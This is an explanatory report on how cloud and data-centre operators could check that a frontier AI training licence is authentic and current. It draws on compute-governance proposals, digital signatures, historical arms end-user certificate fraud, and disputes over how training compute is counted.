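# Verifying that a frontier AI training licence is genuine and current

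## What an AI training licence would be and what an operator has to check

An AI training licence would be official permission to carry out one specified large training run within stated limits. Training is the stage at which an AI model gets its abilities. A developer starts with a network of random numbers and adjusts them over weeks or months by running enormous amounts of data through specialised chips. Several proposals would forbid the largest runs without a public authority's prior approval, and would require the companies that own the chips to turn away any customer without it. No international licence of this kind exists as of December 2026, but designs have been published, and people have long experience checking other documents at a distance, such as passports, arms-export papers and the certificates behind secure websites.

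The operator, which is the cloud provider or data-centre company whose chips run the training, would check the licence. The holder is the organisation that receives the licence, and the issuing authority is the body entitled to grant and sign it. Most proposals state the size of a training run as a total in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. A chip's speed is given in FLOP per second. A licence's compute cap is the largest total FLOP it allows.

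### Why compute, and why the operators

Governments have used the amount of computation ("compute") used to train a model as a stand-in for risk, because a developer has to plan and pay for it in advance. Regulators would presumably prefer to act on dangerous abilities directly, but Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it.

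*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board that does not state the UN's own position, gives five reasons for focusing on compute. The amount needed for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Compute is detectable because it sits in large buildings. It is excludable because a supplier can withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. It is also measurable, and its supply is concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Belfield compares this with nuclear trade, where each controlled dual-use item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

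For a licence, excludability matters most. An operator can decline to hand over 30,000 chips, and without the chips the run does not happen.

Training compute is a useful but imperfect stand-in, though, according to the *Summary* of verification work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt or limit AI development. Its researchers warn that monitoring only very large data centres gives anyone trying to evade the rules a reason to spread a run over many smaller ones, and that better algorithms will keep changing which hardware needs monitoring. Belfield accepts that algorithmic improvements or advances in distributed training would weaken the case for the whole approach. Even a perfect document check at large data centres would not catch a training run carried out elsewhere.

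*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for giving operators the job. It proposes four roles for them: securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying customers and their activities, and enforcing rules, which could include refusing compute to developers who lack a licence. It cites as precedents airlines, which check passengers' identities and deny boarding, and banks, which identify customers under money-laundering rules. It also argues that operators already have most of the information they need. Billing records and basic hardware data are probably enough to tell whether a workload is large-scale training and how much compute it has used, without looking at the customer's code. Operators can't learn finer details from these records, such as what data went into the model.

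Heim and colleagues based their American case study on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since repealed. Their reasoning about the operator's position does not depend on the order, and neither do two difficulties they raised. The first is that some AI companies own their data centres, so the operator and the customer are the same firm. Heim and colleagues wanted the duties to apply there too, but it is hard to see how such a firm could be the only checker of its own licence. The second is that if only some countries require the check, training can move to the others.

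### The proposals, and the nearest current practice

The most explicit licensing scheme comes from the campaign group ControlAI. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* has three licences, all of them from national regulators:

- a training licence for any developer who wants to train a model above 10^25 FLOP, conditional on plans for reducing risk, including shutdown procedures
- a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second, which would have to track their hardware and identify their customers
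- an application licence for developers who build on a licensed model, with automatic approval where they add no significant capability

The regulator could revoke the licence of a developer who broke its prohibitions, so an operator could not assume that a licence was still valid.

A site running at exactly the threshold of 10^17 FLOP per second would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Setting the site threshold this low would still be useful because it would cover many of the smaller sites over which someone might spread a run, which partly addresses the worry about distributed training.

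Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, instead divides licensing by stage. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, OpenAI would apply for a second licence to train a model in one of them, and OpenAI would need a third to deploy the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a lighter system, in which developers would notify their host government or an international body before a large training run, and operators would verify that notification before granting access. The Board adds that this system could develop into licensing.

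Belfield's plan is the most international of these. Companies would first notify their government of planned frontier training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval in advance, as some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches already do. Belfield would place an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, above the national regulators. It would set common standards, monitor whether companies and countries kept to them, and promote access to the technology. An accompanying chip agreement would bar states without a certified regime from importing the most advanced chips.

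National regulators, rather than the international agency, sign the licences under ControlAI's scheme, as they do under Belfield's. So an "international" training licence would most likely be a national document that operators in other countries had agreed to honour, and data centres would regularly receive licences issued by foreign regulators. ControlAI requires data centres to know their customers, and the UN's scientists have them "verify" a notification, but none of these proposals gives a procedure for checking a licence.

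The nearest current practice is American, and it concerns finished models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A classified test of hacking ability determines which models count, rather than training compute. Section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ended public access to them. It lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI meanwhile limited the first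 release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress called the result de facto licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same view in June. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in August but has not published it, and in early November it declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description of how these models were released, but the order gives data-centre operators no document to check before training starts. A Commerce rule of November 2026, reported by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*,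 does use formal licences, but for sales of AI chips to third-party data centres abroad, not for training runs.

### An example licence

Suppose an issuing authority grants a developer a licence for one training run of up to 2×10^26 FLOP within 120 days. That limit is twenty times ControlAI's threshold and ten times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The developer rents 50,000 chips from two operators, and each chip sustains 4×10^14 FLOP per second.

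| | Operator A | Operator B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| FLOP per second | 1.2×10^19 | 0.8×10^19 | 2×10^19 |
| FLOP per day | 1.037×10^24 | 0.691×10^24 | 1.728×10^24 |
| FLOP after 120 days without a stop | 1.244×10^26 | 0.829×10^26 | 2.074×10^26 |

At 1.728×10^24 FLOP a day, the run reaches its cap after about 115.7 days. If it ran for the full 120 days, it would exceed the cap by nearly 4%. Operator A would then have recorded compute equal to 62% of the cap and operator B 41%, so neither could detect the breach from its own records.

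The schedule also leaves only about four days to spare, so if a check delayed the start by a week, the developer could not finish the licensed run in time. Customers would therefore press operators to check quickly, and a wrongful refusal would do real damage.

### The five questions

When the developer sends operator A the licence and asks for 30,000 chips, the operator has to answer five questions. A licence can pass on any four and still fail on the other.

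1. Is the document authentic? Someone may have invented it, or altered a real one, for instance by raising the cap.
2. Was its issuer entitled to issue it? A genuine signature from a body with no authority over the run, or from one that other countries have stopped recognising, is worth nothing.
3. Is the presenter the holder? A digital file copies perfectly, so possession of a licence proves very little about who is presenting it.
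4. Is it still in force? The expiry date is on the document. A cancellation that came later cannot be, so the operator needs fresh information from somewhere else.
5. Does it cover this job? The licence may be real and current but belong to a different run, or operator B may already have supplied part of the compute that the developer now wants from A.

The first two questions are about the document and whoever signed it, and an operator could settle them once, before the run begins. Cancellation and overuse can both happen on day 80, so the fourth and fifth need repeated answers while the chips are running. (Some designs would have the chips themselves enforce the limits, which would take part of the job away from the operator's staff.)

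### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

Cryptography gives a strong answer to whether a licence is authentic and a partial answer to the other questions. Four ideas are enough to understand how.

A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a number of fixed length, called a hash, which serves as a short fingerprint of the file. The widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but if someone changes the cap in the licence from 2×10^26 to 3×10^26, about half the bits in the hash change. Different files with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes. Finding such a pair by the standard method would take around 2^128 attempts, or 3.4×10^38, which is about a trillion times the number of operations in the entire example run.

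A key pair is two linked numbers that the issuing authority generates together. The authority keeps the secret key to itself and publishes the public key. Working out the secret key from the public one has to be infeasible in practice.

A digital signature combines the two. RSA, a widely known scheme, shows the steps, here with unrealistically small numbers. The authority multiplies two primes, 3 and 11, to get 33. It publishes 33 and the number 3 as its public key and keeps 7 as its secret key. (The 3 and the 7 fit together because 3×7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 20, which is (3−1)×(11−1).) Suppose the hash of the licence is 4. To sign, the authority computes 4^7 = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature, which the authority attaches to the licence. To check it, the operator computes 16^3 = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The operator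 also hashes the licence it received. If that hash is also 4, the signature is valid. If someone has edited the file, the hash is different, perhaps 9, and the check fails.

A forger would need the secret key, 7, to sign the edited file, and would have to factor 33 to find it. Factoring 33 is easy, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits. Real schemes also pad the hash before signing. Many newer systems use different mathematics, but the signer still hashes the document and signs the hash with the secret key, and the verifier still checks the signature with the public key.

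A valid signature shows operator A that someone with the matching secret key signed this exact file, but not who that person is. A forger can generate a new key pair, sign an invented licence, and send it with the public key under a regulator's name, and the signature will still be valid. A thief who has copied the regulator's secret key can also sign false licences that pass the check.

A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person, organisation or website. Whenever a web browser opens a secure page, it uses a key it already holds to check a certificate authority's signature on the website's certificate. The developer could also have a certificate, and could prove that it is the holder by signing a fresh message from the operator with its secret key.

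Each certificate needs another key to check it, so the chain has to end at a key the operator accepts without further proof. For training licences, such keys would be on the operator's trust list, its list of accepted issuing authorities. If national regulators do the licensing, as ControlAI and Belfield both suppose, that list could include dozens of countries, and somebody would have to decide which to include.

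## How export licences and end-user certificates have been forged and misused

Governments that license arms exports rely on documents from foreign authorities, much as data centre operators would if they honoured training licences from dozens of countries. The main document is the end-user certificate, in which the buyer or the buyer's government states who will receive the weapons and what they are for. Traffickers have forged, altered, bought and copied these certificates for decades, and UN investigators have published details of many cases.

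### How the certificate enters an export decision

A company that wants to sell rifles abroad needs an export licence from its own government. It gets an end-user certificate from the buyer, which lists the type and quantity of weapons, the destination, the end user and the intended use. The certificate often includes a promise not to pass the weapons on without permission. If the buyer is a foreign army, an official there signs and stamps the certificate. The company attaches it to its licence application, and licensing officials consider it alongside whatever else they know about the risk that the weapons will be diverted to someone else.

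Once traffickers have an export licence, they can usually get the goods past customs and send them elsewhere fairly easily, according to *Who's Buying?*, the Small Arms Survey's 2008 study of the ten leading exporters of small arms.

*The Arms Trade Treaty* (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes authentication, which establishes that nobody has forged or tampered with a document, from verification, which establishes that what it states is true. *Study on the Development of a Framework* (Wood and Danssaert, 2011), written for the UN, assigns authentication to the exporting state, whose embassy or consular agents usually check the signature, the signatory's authority and the stamp. The study says the importing state should help if asked.

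In the arms trade, the seller collects the end-user certificate but a public official judges it. An operator checking a training licence would do both, and would lose a large customer by rejecting it. Companies sometimes catch forgeries. UN experts on Iran reported that a private firm had alerted its authorities to a certificate crudely copied from a template on a government website. But that firm probably had less at stake than an operator with 30,000 chips to rent out would.

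According to Bromley and Griffiths (2010), in *End-User Certificates*, the Swedish authorities supply their own end-user certificate form on banknote paper. The exporter has the customer complete it, and the Swedish embassy in the buyer's country passes a signed copy to the licensing authority. The special paper makes forgery harder, but the route probably matters more, because an official in the buyer's capital handles the document before anyone in Sweden relies on it.

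### Forged and altered certificates

In the early 1990s a Polish licensing official relied on poorly forged documents to approve an arms sale to the People's Democratic Republic of Yemen, which had ceased to exist two years earlier when it merged with North Yemen. The weapons went to Croatia, then under a UN embargo. The official told investigators that the documents had raised no doubts, according to *Examining Options to Enhance Common Understanding* (2015), a study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Polish authorities did not check foreign documents with embassies at the time.

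It is often hard to establish that a certificate is forged. A UN panel reported in 2001 that a company based in Guinea and several brokers had used certificates naming Guinea's armed forces as the buyer to obtain small arms, missiles, helicopters and cargo aircraft in Eastern Europe for Liberia, which was under embargo. Guinea's authorities told the panel that the certificates were forged, and UNIDIR also classes them as forgeries.

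However, a denial doesn't prove that a certificate was forged. The head of Burkina Faso's presidential guard also denied signing certificates found in Romania, but UN investigators concluded that they were authentic. Governments and officials have a reason to disown a certificate that helped arm an embargoed force, whether or not it is genuine.

In July 2025 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing Petar Mirchev, a Bulgarian, of conspiring to arm a Mexican drug cartel. The crime-research organisation Global Initiative (2025) reports that his network allegedly produced an end-user certificate naming Tanzania's army as the buyer, and a delivery document fraudulently signed in the name of a senior defence official. A test shipment of 50 AK-47 rifles and 140,000 rounds left Bulgaria in July 2024, and investigators seized it after tracing the payments. Global Initiative refers to a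 forged Tanzanian seal but also blames political corruption in Tanzania for access to false certificates, so it isn't clear whether someone forged the paperwork, bought it, or both. These remain allegations, but by this account a tip-off from informants exposed the scheme, rather than a check on the documents.

Other misused certificates begin as genuine documents. In 2016 Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, found that a European state had authorised an ammunition export on a certificate with the broker's name blacked out. The ammunition later reached an armed group in Sudan. Domit and colleagues do not say who blacked out the name or why, but the licensing authority accepted the certificate even though the gap was plainly visible.

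A subtler example is a Burkina Faso certificate dated 13 June 2005, for 450,000 rounds and 200 rockets, which turned out to be a false version of an authentic one with the same date and reference number. The broker named on it was closely linked to a Hungarian firm without a brokering licence and to a Seychelles company that the authorities there had struck off. Smugglers of AI chips have used shell companies too. An official who saw only the false version would have had little reason to suspect it, but could have settled the matter by asking Burkina Faso, as the UN investigators eventually did.

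### Genuine certificates put to false use

Corrupt officials have sold real certificates. Small Arms Survey describes one from Rwanda in 2003, on defence ministry letterhead and signed by an authorised official, with the date, supplier and goods left blank. It cost 200 dollars, and one from Chad cost 2,000. Zaire's government reportedly gave brokers authentic certificates in return for money and diamonds from UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement under UN embargo. The arms arrived in Zaire and then went on to UNITA.

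According to Small Arms Survey, most officials who sell end-user certificates will not vouch for them if a foreign licensing officer calls to check, so a phone call to the issuer catches these certificates as well as outright forgeries. A few will assure the caller that everything is in order, for a much higher fee that is sometimes a percentage of the deal. An operator that checked a training licence only with the person who signed it could be deceived in the same way.

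There is less evidence of reuse. Bromley and Griffiths reproduce certificates attributed to Equatorial Guinea and Chad that name no exporter. Several sellers could have presented them in several countries, but the certificates don't show that any did. Bromley and Griffiths also describe an intermediary that presented a Tanzanian certificate naming a different intermediary. The exporting country's law did not forbid this. The closest recorded case to reuse is from Côte d'Ivoire, whose head of state signed a certificate in 2000. A Ukrainian broker made several unauthorised copies, and the Ivorian ambassador who had authenticated the original said his signature on the copies was forged.

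So the copying in that case also required forgery. Copying a digitally signed licence would not, since the signature stays valid on every copy. Moving from paper to signed files would therefore make reuse easier unless someone also recorded who used each licence and how often.

In the last kind of fraud, the certificate is real but the buyer breaks the promise in it. In February 2012 a company in the United Arab Emirates signed for 800,000 rounds of Albanian ammunition on its government's behalf. The certificate stated that the goods were for the country's own needs. The flight had permission to go to Abu Dhabi, but it went to Benghazi in Libya, which was under an arms embargo. The signed delivery document, which exporters use to detect this kind of diversion, was also misleading.

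North Korea bought six Chinese trucks and declared on the end-user certificate that they would carry timber. The trucks reached the stated buyer, but in 2012 six missile launchers, apparently built on them, appeared in a military parade. A UN panel judged it most likely that North Korea had deliberately broken its guarantee. The AI equivalent would be a developer that used its own licence, on the agreed chips, to train a different model from the one it had declared.

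Unclear wording in a buyer's promise sometimes contributes to misuse. In 2003 Switzerland exported more than 225,000 grenades to a Middle Eastern country that had signed a declaration promising not to re-export them. The buyer gave some to another country the following year, and investigators later found Swiss grenades of this kind in Syria. The declaration had not made clear that a gift counted as a re-export. Switzerland has since rewritten it, and in 2013 began systematically inspecting delivered weapons on site. A training licence would need to be similarly clear about, for example, whether restarting a failed run uses up part of the permitted compute.

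Operators would have one advantage over arms exporters, who need the buyer's cooperation to inspect weapons after export. Rented chips stay in the operator's building, where staff can measure their use and switch them off.

### How often officials ask, and why they often do not

None of these studies could determine how often governments authenticate end-user certificates. Small Arms Survey found suitable laws in nearly all of the ten leading exporting countries, but almost none of their governments released anything about how officials applied them, and it was unclear whether anyone checked the certificates systematically. Bromley and Griffiths reported two years later that proper scrutiny was often lacking. UNIDIR documented a series of cases in which a simple check might have stopped a shipment, but could not determine how many other shipments had been checked.

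In a 2025 study, Domit and colleagues read the 70 public reports that governments had filed under the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. At least 61 governments reported using end-user documents, and 52 reported supplying them on request. The reports contain much less information about what happens after a certificate arrives.

Officials do not check more partly because end-user certificates have no common format. UN investigators found that a certificate could be little more than a letter on headed paper with a seal and a signature. In 2019 Conflict Armament Research analysed 75 end-user documents from 15 countries. Nearly half had no unique reference number, only 35 clearly named the exporting company, and 14 gave its full address. Two documents issued five years apart by the same authority shared a reference number, which Domit and colleagues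 think was probably due to bad record-keeping rather than fraud. Because genuine certificates can be this inconsistent, a missing number is weak evidence of forgery.

Officials checking a certificate also need to know whom to contact. In 2010, Bromley and Griffiths recommended that governments exchange sample certificates and contact details for the ministries that issue them. By September 2009, 47 of the 56 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had exchanged samples, but many of the problem certificates came from non-member countries in Africa, Asia and the Americas. In 2025, Domit and colleagues were still proposing a shared list of officials authorised to sign certificates.

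Libya's experience suggests that a list of authorised signatories would not be enough by itself. Its government told the UN that only two people could sign certificates for arms imports, but UN experts obtained certificates signed by other defence ministry officials, which buyers had used in attempts to acquire more than 65,000 assault rifles. A similar list for training licences would protect only the operators that checked it and rejected licences signed by anyone else.

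Finally, many officials have no firm duty to verify certificates. Wood and Danssaert call the existing national systems "a relatively ad hoc patchwork". Italian law requires embassies to check certificates, but Belgian officials could make exceptions case by case, and Brazil reported contacting the importing government where it saw a risk. Letting officials decide when to check saves work, but a competent forger will try to make the application look routine. A licensing scheme for AI could avoid this problem by requiring the same check every time, which takes little work when a computer does it.

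### Why there is no reliable rate of forgery

Undetected cases are missing from the record. UNIDIR notes that UN experts have limited resources and investigate only a fraction of diversions, mostly those involving embargoed countries. All 75 documents in the 2019 sample were linked to weapons already known to have been diverted, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common bad paperwork is in the trade as a whole.

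American figures leave the rate of misuse very uncertain. In the 2006 fiscal year the State Department's Blue Lantern programme carried out 613 checks on arms buyers and deliveries, covering slightly under 1% of licence applications and other export requests. It closed 489 cases that year and judged 94 of them, or 19%, "unfavorable". But officials had picked the transactions that looked riskiest. If they had caught every bad one among the more than 61,000 requests, the overall rate would have been about 0.15%. The true rate could lie anywhere between 0.15% and 19%, and an unfavourable result did not necessarily mean a forged document.

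The relative frequency of each kind of certificate fraud is also uncertain. Small Arms Survey says certificates backed by an official who will lie on the telephone are much rarer than the others, but it relies on one researcher's experience. A telephone check would miss these certificates, so they may be more common than they appear.

### What a digital signature would catch

If operators had accepted only licences signed with a key on their trust list, most of the forged and altered certificates described above would have failed at once. Exceptions include stolen keys and the key of a defunct authority, such as the former South Yemen's, which would still produce valid signatures until somebody removed it from the list.

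The other three kinds would pass a signature check. Signatures would end the trade in blank certificates, since filling in the blanks afterwards would invalidate the signature, but a corrupt official could sign the completed version instead. A reused licence has a real signature, as does a licence whose holder intends to break its terms. Detecting any of the three requires information from outside the document.

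| Kind of fraud | Recorded case | Would a digital signature expose it? | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly forged | Certificate from a Yemeni state that no longer existed | Yes, if the trust list is up to date and nobody has stolen a key | Compare the signature with the trust list, or ask the supposed issuer |
| Genuine but altered | Certificate with the broker's name blacked out | Yes | Check the signature on the whole document, or compare it with the issuer's copy |
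| Genuine but bought from a corrupt official | Zairean certificates supplied to UNITA's brokers | No | Ask a second office as well as the signatory, and let outsiders see which licences an authority has issued |
| Genuine but reused | Ivorian certificate copied by a broker, with forged signatures on the copies | No | Keep a shared record of each licence's use, and make the presenter prove that it is the holder |
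| Genuine, but the holder diverts the goods | Ammunition for the United Arab Emirates flown to Benghazi | No | Monitor what happens after approval, which for training means measuring the compute and checking what it is used for |

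## The licence as a digitally signed document with limits on compute and time

Many end-user certificates lacked a reference number, an exporter's name or clear conditions. A digital signature would not have supplied them, because it protects only what the authority wrote before signing. A training licence therefore needs a fixed set of fields. The set below is illustrative, written for the example run of 2×10^26 FLOP and not taken from a published design.

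| Field | Example | Fraud or dispute it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer and key identifier | Regulator of country X, key 7 | An operator uses the wrong public key after the regulator has changed keys |
| Serial number | 41 | Someone confuses two licences, or cancels the wrong one |
| Holder | Developer D, with its company registration number | A company with a similar name claims the licence |
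| Holder's public key | A long number | Someone presents a copied file |
| Run identifier | Run D-3, with a hash of the training plan filed with the regulator | The holder trains a different model, or swaps the plan later |
| Compute cap | 2×10^26 FLOP, under version 2 of the counting rules | The holder trains for longer than agreed, or disputes how to count |
| Start and end | 00:00 UTC on 1 March 2027 to 00:00 UTC on 29 June 2027 | The holder reuses an old licence, or argues about time zones |
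| Permitted operators and sites | Operator A, site 1, 30,000 chips; operator B, site 2, 20,000 chips | The holder takes the same file to a third operator |
| Status address | Web address of the regulator's registry | The operator does not know whom to ask about cancellation |

The signature has to cover every field. A forger can still invent a whole licence and include the address of a website that confirms it, so an operator should verify the signature before using the licence's status address.

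### The operator's offline check

Operator A can do most of the check without contacting the regulator, using the file, a clock and its trust list.

1. Parse the file strictly. Refuse it if a field is missing, appears twice or is unfamiliar to the software. If a file contained two caps, one program might read the first and another the last.
2. Find the issuer and key identifier on the trust list, and take the public key from there. A key that arrives with the licence proves nothing.
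3. Use the signature method that the trust list gives for that key. Some early software for signed web tokens let the sender choose the method, and accepted tokens marked as unsigned.
4. Hash the signed part exactly as it arrived, and check the signature against the hash.
5. Compare the start and end dates with the clock and with the requested booking.
6. Look for operator A's own name and site among the permitted ones.
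7. Compare the requested chips and days with the limits. Operator A's booking passes this step, even though the two operators' bookings together exceed the cap.
8. Ask the presenter to sign a fresh message with the key named in the licence.
9. Accept the licence provisionally or refuse it, and keep the file and the reason either way.

A computer can do all of this in well under a second, apart from waiting for the presenter's reply.

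An offline check can't detect that a licence has since been cancelled, but a short licence limits how long it can still be used. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealed AI chips that could block very large training runs without a cryptographic licence. The authority could give the licence a time limit and effectively cancel it by not renewing it. Petrie and colleagues argue that this is the only reliable remote off switch, because a chip's owner could keep a shutdown message from reaching it.

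An honest operator would not block such a message, but its connection to the regulator might fail. If the regulator issued the example licence in 30-day pieces, operators relying on the file alone could use at most 26% of the cap after a cancellation. With weekly pieces, they could use at most 6%. But the example run has only about four days to spare, so a few late renewals would ruin it.

### What happens when someone changes one digit

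The small RSA key used earlier can show why step 4 works. Its public numbers are 33 and 3, and its secret number is 7. Suppose the licence contains only its serial number (41), its cap in units of 10^26 FLOP (2) and its length in days (120). That gives six digits: 4, 1, 2, 1, 2, 0. As a crude hash, multiply each digit by its position, add the results, and take the remainder after dividing by 33:

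4×1 + 1×2 + 2×3 + 1×4 + 2×5 + 0×6 = 26

The regulator raises 26 to the power of 7 and divides by 33. The remainder, 5, is the signature. The operator cubes 5 to get 125, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 26, which matches the number the regulator started with.

If someone raises the cap from 2 to 3, the sum becomes 29. The signature still gives 26, so the operator refuses the licence. The operator can't tell from the mismatch which digit changed, or whether the cause was fraud or a damaged file, so the sensible next step is to ask the regulator for a clean copy.

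This crude hash would be useless because a forger could raise the cap to 3, change the serial number to 11 and get 26 again, so the old signature would pass. With SHA-256, finding a second file with the same hash as a particular licence would take about 2^256 attempts by trial and error.

### Choosing a file format

X.509 is the format of the certificates behind secure websites. It has fields for the issuer, serial number, holder, holder's key, dates and status address, and a licensing scheme could add the compute cap, training run and sites as extensions. An issuer can mark an extension as critical, which requires software that doesn't understand it to reject the certificate, so marking the cap as critical would make old software refuse a licence whose cap it couldn't read. The drawbacks are that people need a program to read the binary file and that a certificate normally carries only one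 signature.

Signed JSON tokens, which many websites use for logins, are easier to build and inspect. But under their standard, software ignores fields it doesn't understand unless the application requires otherwise, so an operator's system could approve a token while overlooking the compute cap. Many programs also cannot store 2×10^26 exactly as a JSON number. The rounding error is trivial, but a program that rewrites the number before checking the signature will change the characters and reject a genuine licence. Writing the cap as text avoids this.

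The World Wide Web Consortium's Verifiable Credentials standard covers digital versions of documents such as diplomas and permits. It allows several signatures on one credential, and some of its signing methods let a holder reveal only part of the credential. It also leaves enough choices open that two systems can both follow the standard and still be unable to check each other's credentials.

Any of the three formats would work if the participating countries agreed on exact fields, one or two signature methods and a rule that operators reject anything unfamiliar. That agreement probably matters more than the choice of format. X.509 has the safest default, and Verifiable Credentials suit a scheme in which several governments sign.

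### Guarding the signing key

Website certificate authorities keep their secret keys in hardware security modules, devices that generate a key internally, sign files on request and never release the key. Many also erase the key if someone forces them open. Petrie and colleagues want AI chips to have similar protection, so that tampering erases the key a chip uses to sign claims about its own work.

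Certificate authorities usually keep a top-level key offline and use it only to approve working keys. If someone steals a working key, the authority can withdraw that key and reissue the documents signed with it, without replacing the top-level key that everyone relies on.

A licensing authority would sign far fewer documents. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre, suggests using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. With so few licences to sign, a regulator could keep even its working key offline and gather several officials for each signature.

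A security module stops people from copying the signing key, but it will sign whatever its authorised users submit, so a corrupt official could still use it to sign a false licence. Requiring approval from two separate offices would make this harder.

### Requiring several authorities to sign

Governments could also require signatures from more than one country. Petrie and colleagues mention licences that must be signed by any one of a set of governments, by a majority of them, or by all of them.

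Suppose there are five authorities, each with a 2% chance in a given year of losing its key or signing a false licence. If a licence needs only one signature, a forger needs just one authority to fail, and the chance of that is 9.6%. If it needs three, the chance that enough authorities fail is less than 0.01%. Requiring all five signatures would make forgery even harder, but would give every government a veto. If each authority had a 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign a legitimate licence, the developer would fail to get all five signatures 23% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for any three. These figures assume that authorities fail independently, which is optimistic if they are close allies or use the same software.

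In the simplest method, each authority signs separately and the operator counts the valid signatures. Threshold signing instead produces a single signature from shares of one secret key. In the small example, two authorities could split the secret number 7 into 2 and 5. To sign the hash 26, one raises it to the power of 2 and divides by 33, leaving a remainder of 16. The other raises it to the power of 5 and divides by 33, leaving 23. Multiplying 16 by 23 gives 368, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. This is the same signature as before, but neither authority ever had the whole key. More elaborate schemes let any three out of five authorities produce the signature.

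Separate signatures seem better for an international licence, because investigators could see which governments had approved a false one. Threshold signing would be more useful inside a single regulator, which could divide its key among offices in different buildings.

### Which operations count towards the cap

The holder and the operator also need to agree on what the cap measures. Most existing counting rules help regulators decide which models to scrutinize, and a rough estimate is often good enough for that. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A developer that reported 2×10^26 FLOP under this rule might have used between 1.4×10^26 and 2.6×10^26.

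The *Issue Brief* on measuring compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, allows approximations that change the total by less than 5%. That limit is much tighter, but 5% of the example cap is 10^25 FLOP, the point at which ControlAI would require a training licence.

The Frontier Model Forum would also exclude recomputation, as the European Commission does. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later, which adds work for the chips without making the model more capable. Excluding it is reasonable when judging a model, but an operator watching the chips from outside sees this extra work too. Recomputing all intermediate results adds about a third to the operations.

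The choice of method can matter even more. One method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they actually reach. Erben and colleagues put utilisation at 20–60% for large models. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts a cruder version, at least for initial assessments, that leaves utilisation out. If the 50,000 chips in the example are Nvidia H100s, with a peak of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second, the same run reaches its cap on very different dates:

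| Method of counting | Days until the run reaches its cap |
|---|---|
| Useful operations only, at 4×10^14 FLOP per second per chip | 116 |
| The same run, with full recomputation included | 87 |
| Chip-days multiplied by peak speed | 47 |

Another method estimates training compute from the model's design. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) × the number of tokens (the pieces of text used in training). A model with 10^12 parameters and 3.3×10^13 tokens needs about 2×10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the hardware and design methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose requiring both estimates and averaging them, but their main text specifies a geometric mean and their annex a harmonic mean. If one estimate were three times the other, the geometric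 mean would be 15% higher than the harmonic mean, which could determine whether a run had broken its licence.

Chips can perform more operations per second on less precise numbers, but the European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation equally. A licence should probably do the same, because weighting operations by precision would require the operator to know which number format the customer was using.

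### Failed runs, fine-tuning and the meaning of "one run"

The licence needs a rule on whether compute used in a failed run counts towards the cap. If the example run fails on day 40 and the developer has to start again, the failed run will have used 35% of the cap. If that compute counts, the new attempt can be only 65% of the planned size. If it doesn't, the new attempt needs another 116 days and will reach the licence's end date before it finishes. Most failures lose much less work than this, because developers normally save copies of a model as they train it.

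The Frontier Model Forum would leave discarded versions and branches out of the compute count because they add nothing to the final model. But an operator can't tell whether a customer has discarded a branch, and the Forum's members would benefit from a narrow count. For enforcing a cap, it seems better to count every operation on the assigned chips and set the cap high enough to allow for ordinary failures and recomputation. A developer with few failures could then use the spare allowance to train a larger model. To limit that, the regulator could also fix the number of parameters and tokens in the training plan and inspect them afterwards.

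Counting everything on the assigned chips would still miss work done elsewhere, such as using one AI model to write training data for another. If that data is private, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 has to count all 100. Erben and colleagues would generally exclude reusable data of this kind. The essay Keep the Future Human has the broadest count, which includes data preparation, training, fine-tuning and any other computation that contributed to the model. That may be the best measure of what went into a model, but an operator couldn't apply it without the developer's records of computation done elsewhere.

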